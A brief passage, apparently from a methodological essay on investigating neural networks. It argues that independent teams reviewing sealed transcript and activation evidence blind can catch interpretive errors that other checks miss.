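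Neither measure would reveal a mistake in how the investigators interpreted the transcript or the network's activations. Mahale found that defensible analyses of the same network can disagree. For a serious discovery, a second team should therefore examine the sealed evidence and reach its own conclusion before reading the first team's.
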